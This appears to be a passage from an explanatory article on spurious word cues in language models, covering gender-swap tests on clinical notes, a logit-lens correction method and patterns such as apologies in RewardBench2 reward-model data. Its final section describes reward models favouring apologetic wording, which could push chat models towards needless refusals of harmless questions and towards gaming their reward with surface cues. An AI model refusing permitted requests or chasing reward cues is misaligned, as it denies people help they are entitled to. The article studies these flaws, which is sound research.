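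Across all the conditions, the answer changed in about a quarter of cases. It changed for 53.5 per cent of the summaries when the question was about hypertension, 35.1 per cent for diabetes and 9.7 per cent for gout. The evidence in the summary was the same each time, so at least one of the two answers was wrong.

This works like a name-swap test, and the effect is large, but it probably isn't a pure measure of what the model associates with men and women. The abstract describes a swapped word in the clinical notes, whereas the description of the experiment says that the note stayed the same and only the prompt changed. Discharge summaries usually refer to the patient as "he" or "she", so one of the two prompts would often contradict the note, and the contradiction itself might affect the model's answer. It would also help to know how often the answer changes after an equally small edit unrelated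 to gender, because a model that is close to the line between "yes" and "no" may change its answer for almost any reason.

In a second test, the model had to decide whether a note recorded drug use. Removing mentions of alcohol and smoking changed its answer in 31.7 per cent of notes. These words are more like film directors' names than the words in the first test. People who drink and smoke may well be more likely to use drugs, just as Spielberg's films may be more likely to get good reviews, but neither tendency determines what a particular text says.

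#### Correcting the answers

Telling the model to use only the clinical findings is an obvious remedy, but in Sakib and colleagues' test it led to 126 more wrong answers overall. The instruction corrected 12.9 per cent of the errors and made only 2.8 per cent of the correct answers wrong, but there were many more correct answers than errors to begin with. Asking the model to reason step by step did far more harm. It made 47.5 per cent of the correct answers wrong, counting any reply without a valid answer as wrong.

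Their own method looks at how the model's preference develops from layer to layer. It applies the model's output layer to the vectors in earlier layers, a technique called the *logit lens*, and subtracts the score for "no" from the score for "yes". It compares this difference in an early layer, m₁, with the difference in the last layer, m₂:

- If the two layers favour different answers, the method changes nothing.
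- If they agree and the preference has grown by more than 0.5, it adds m₁ to the final difference, which reinforces the preferred answer.
- If they agree on "yes" but the preference has grown less than that, it subtracts m₁ and so pushes towards "no".

For example, if m₁ is 1.0 and m₂ is 3.0, the method adds 1.0 in favour of "yes". If m₂ is only 1.2, it subtracts 1.0. Reinforcing a preference can correct an error because the model's written answer sometimes differs from the one its layers favour.

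The method corrected 17.7 per cent of the errors and made 1.3 per cent of the correct answers wrong. Although it needs no list of spurious words, it corrected 19.8 per cent of the errors that depended on the patient's gender and only 4.9 per cent of those that didn't. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed with gender fell from 53.5 to 38.0 per cent. Across all conditions it fell only from 25.1 to 21.5 per cent, and for two conditions it rose.

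#### What about the most capable models?

Sakib and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They cite a 2024 study by Zack and colleagues, in which changing only the patient's gender or race affected how GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis in 37 per cent of cases. GPT-4 was a leading model at the time, so the problem wasn't confined to small models, but later models may behave differently.

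None of these studies tests a model given only instructions on film reviews with the directors' names swapped. The experiment would need only existing reviews, a list of names and access to the model. A capable model would probably classify the original "great spinner of a yarn" sentence correctly whichever director it named. Short or ambiguous reviews would be a harder test, because the name can matter most where the text gives little other evidence.

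### Reward models

Word cues can also affect a chat model through the way its developers train it. A *reward model* gives each answer a score r, and it learns from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. The usual formula for the probability that A is the preferred answer is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is logistic regression on the difference between two answers. If "I'm sorry" appears mostly in preferred answers, training can raise the score of any answer that contains it, just as it raises the weight of "Spielberg". When both answers contain the phrase, its effect cancels out.

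Developers then train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A spurious cue makes a film-review classifier mislabel some reviews, but in a reward model it can lead the chat model to use the cue in its own answers.

*UNMASK* applied its search for patterns to RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. It searched six parts of the collection separately and found the following patterns, among others:

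| Part | Pattern in the answer | More common among | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | apologetic words | preferred answers | 25.5 |
| Focus | more than 300 words | rejected answers | 6.4 |
| Focus | more than three bullet points | rejected answers | 6.1 |
| Mathematics | "let me help you solve this step by step" | preferred answers | 22.7 |
| Factuality | section headings | preferred answers | 2.8 |

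In the safety part, 89 per cent of answers with apologetic words were preferred, compared with only about 24 per cent of answers without them, as estimated from the odds ratio. The odds ratio was even higher, at 161, for a narrower pattern in which the prompt concerns personal information and the answer contains a refusal.

Many of the prompts ask for something a model should refuse, and polite refusals tend to include "sorry". The apology itself doesn't make these answers good, and a reward model that scored it would also favour needless refusals of harmless questions.

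*UNMASK* links its findings to earlier research on reward models that favour long or heavily formatted answers. In RewardBench2, though, long answers and bullet points were mostly on the rejected side. A reward model that favours length would do badly on these examples, so the benchmark might expose that bias rather than encourage it. In the benchmark's factuality part, however, section headings were more common among preferred answers. In the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests.

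These are all correlations in the data, and *UNMASK* didn't test any reward model on them. RewardBench2 is also a test collection, and the pairs that developers use for training may contain other patterns. The feature-strength experiments did train a reward model on preferences in which better answers also had a particular style, and the model relied on the style features that had outweighed others in the ordinary classifiers. One could test whether an existing reward model relies on apologies by deleting only "I'm sorry" from a refusal and comparing the scores before and after.
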